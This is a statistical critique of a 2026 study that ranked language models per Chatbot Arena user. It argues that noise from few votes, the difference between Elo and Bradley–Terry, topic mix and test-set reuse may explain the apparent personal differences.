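Chatbot Arena combines millions of people's votes into one ranking of language models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They computed each user's ranking twice, once with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each language model's strength as a parameter, and once with Elo ratings. Under Elo, every language model starts with the same rating and gains or loses up to 32 points after each vote.

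The correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, and suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences.

Bradley–Terry is also more sensitive to noise than Elo. These users asked an average of 59 different questions. If each question led to one vote between two of the 20 models, a model appeared about six times per user. Without shrinkage, Bradley–Terry gives infinite strength to a model that wins all its votes, even if there were only two. Elo keeps a model with few votes close to its starting point, which works like shrinkage. Both methods used the same votes, so the higher Elo correlation shows that the votes contain information about the overall ranking that the Bradley–Terry estimates mostly don't reflect.

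Even the low Elo correlation could be largely due to noise. Suppose every user had the same tastes, and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With six votes per model, a user's observed win rates would have an error of about 20 points, and their correlation with the true rates would be 15/√(15² + 20²), or 0.6. For a user with only 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.43, which equals the observed average. The 15 points is only an assumption, but the example shows that a user's ranking could differ greatly from the overall one without any difference in taste.

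One way to check would be to split each user's votes in half and see whether the two resulting rankings resemble each other more than they resemble the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues don't report such a test. Their confidence intervals show that the average correlations are precise, but not that any one user's ranking is. They also tested each user's correlation separately and found it significantly different from zero for 42.6% of users with Elo and 9.6% with Bradley–Terry. A correlation that isn't significant may mean that the user has unusual preferences or just voted too few times.

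Two users may also rank the models differently because one mostly asks about history and the other about programming, even if both would prefer the same answer to any given question.

Gârbacea and colleagues did find some evidence that the differences are predictable. They trained neural networks on the topics and writing styles of 97 users, then predicted model ratings for the other 18. The error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than when predicting the average rating for everyone. But they had chosen the networks' design by how well it worked on those same 18 people, so the improvement for new users could be much smaller.
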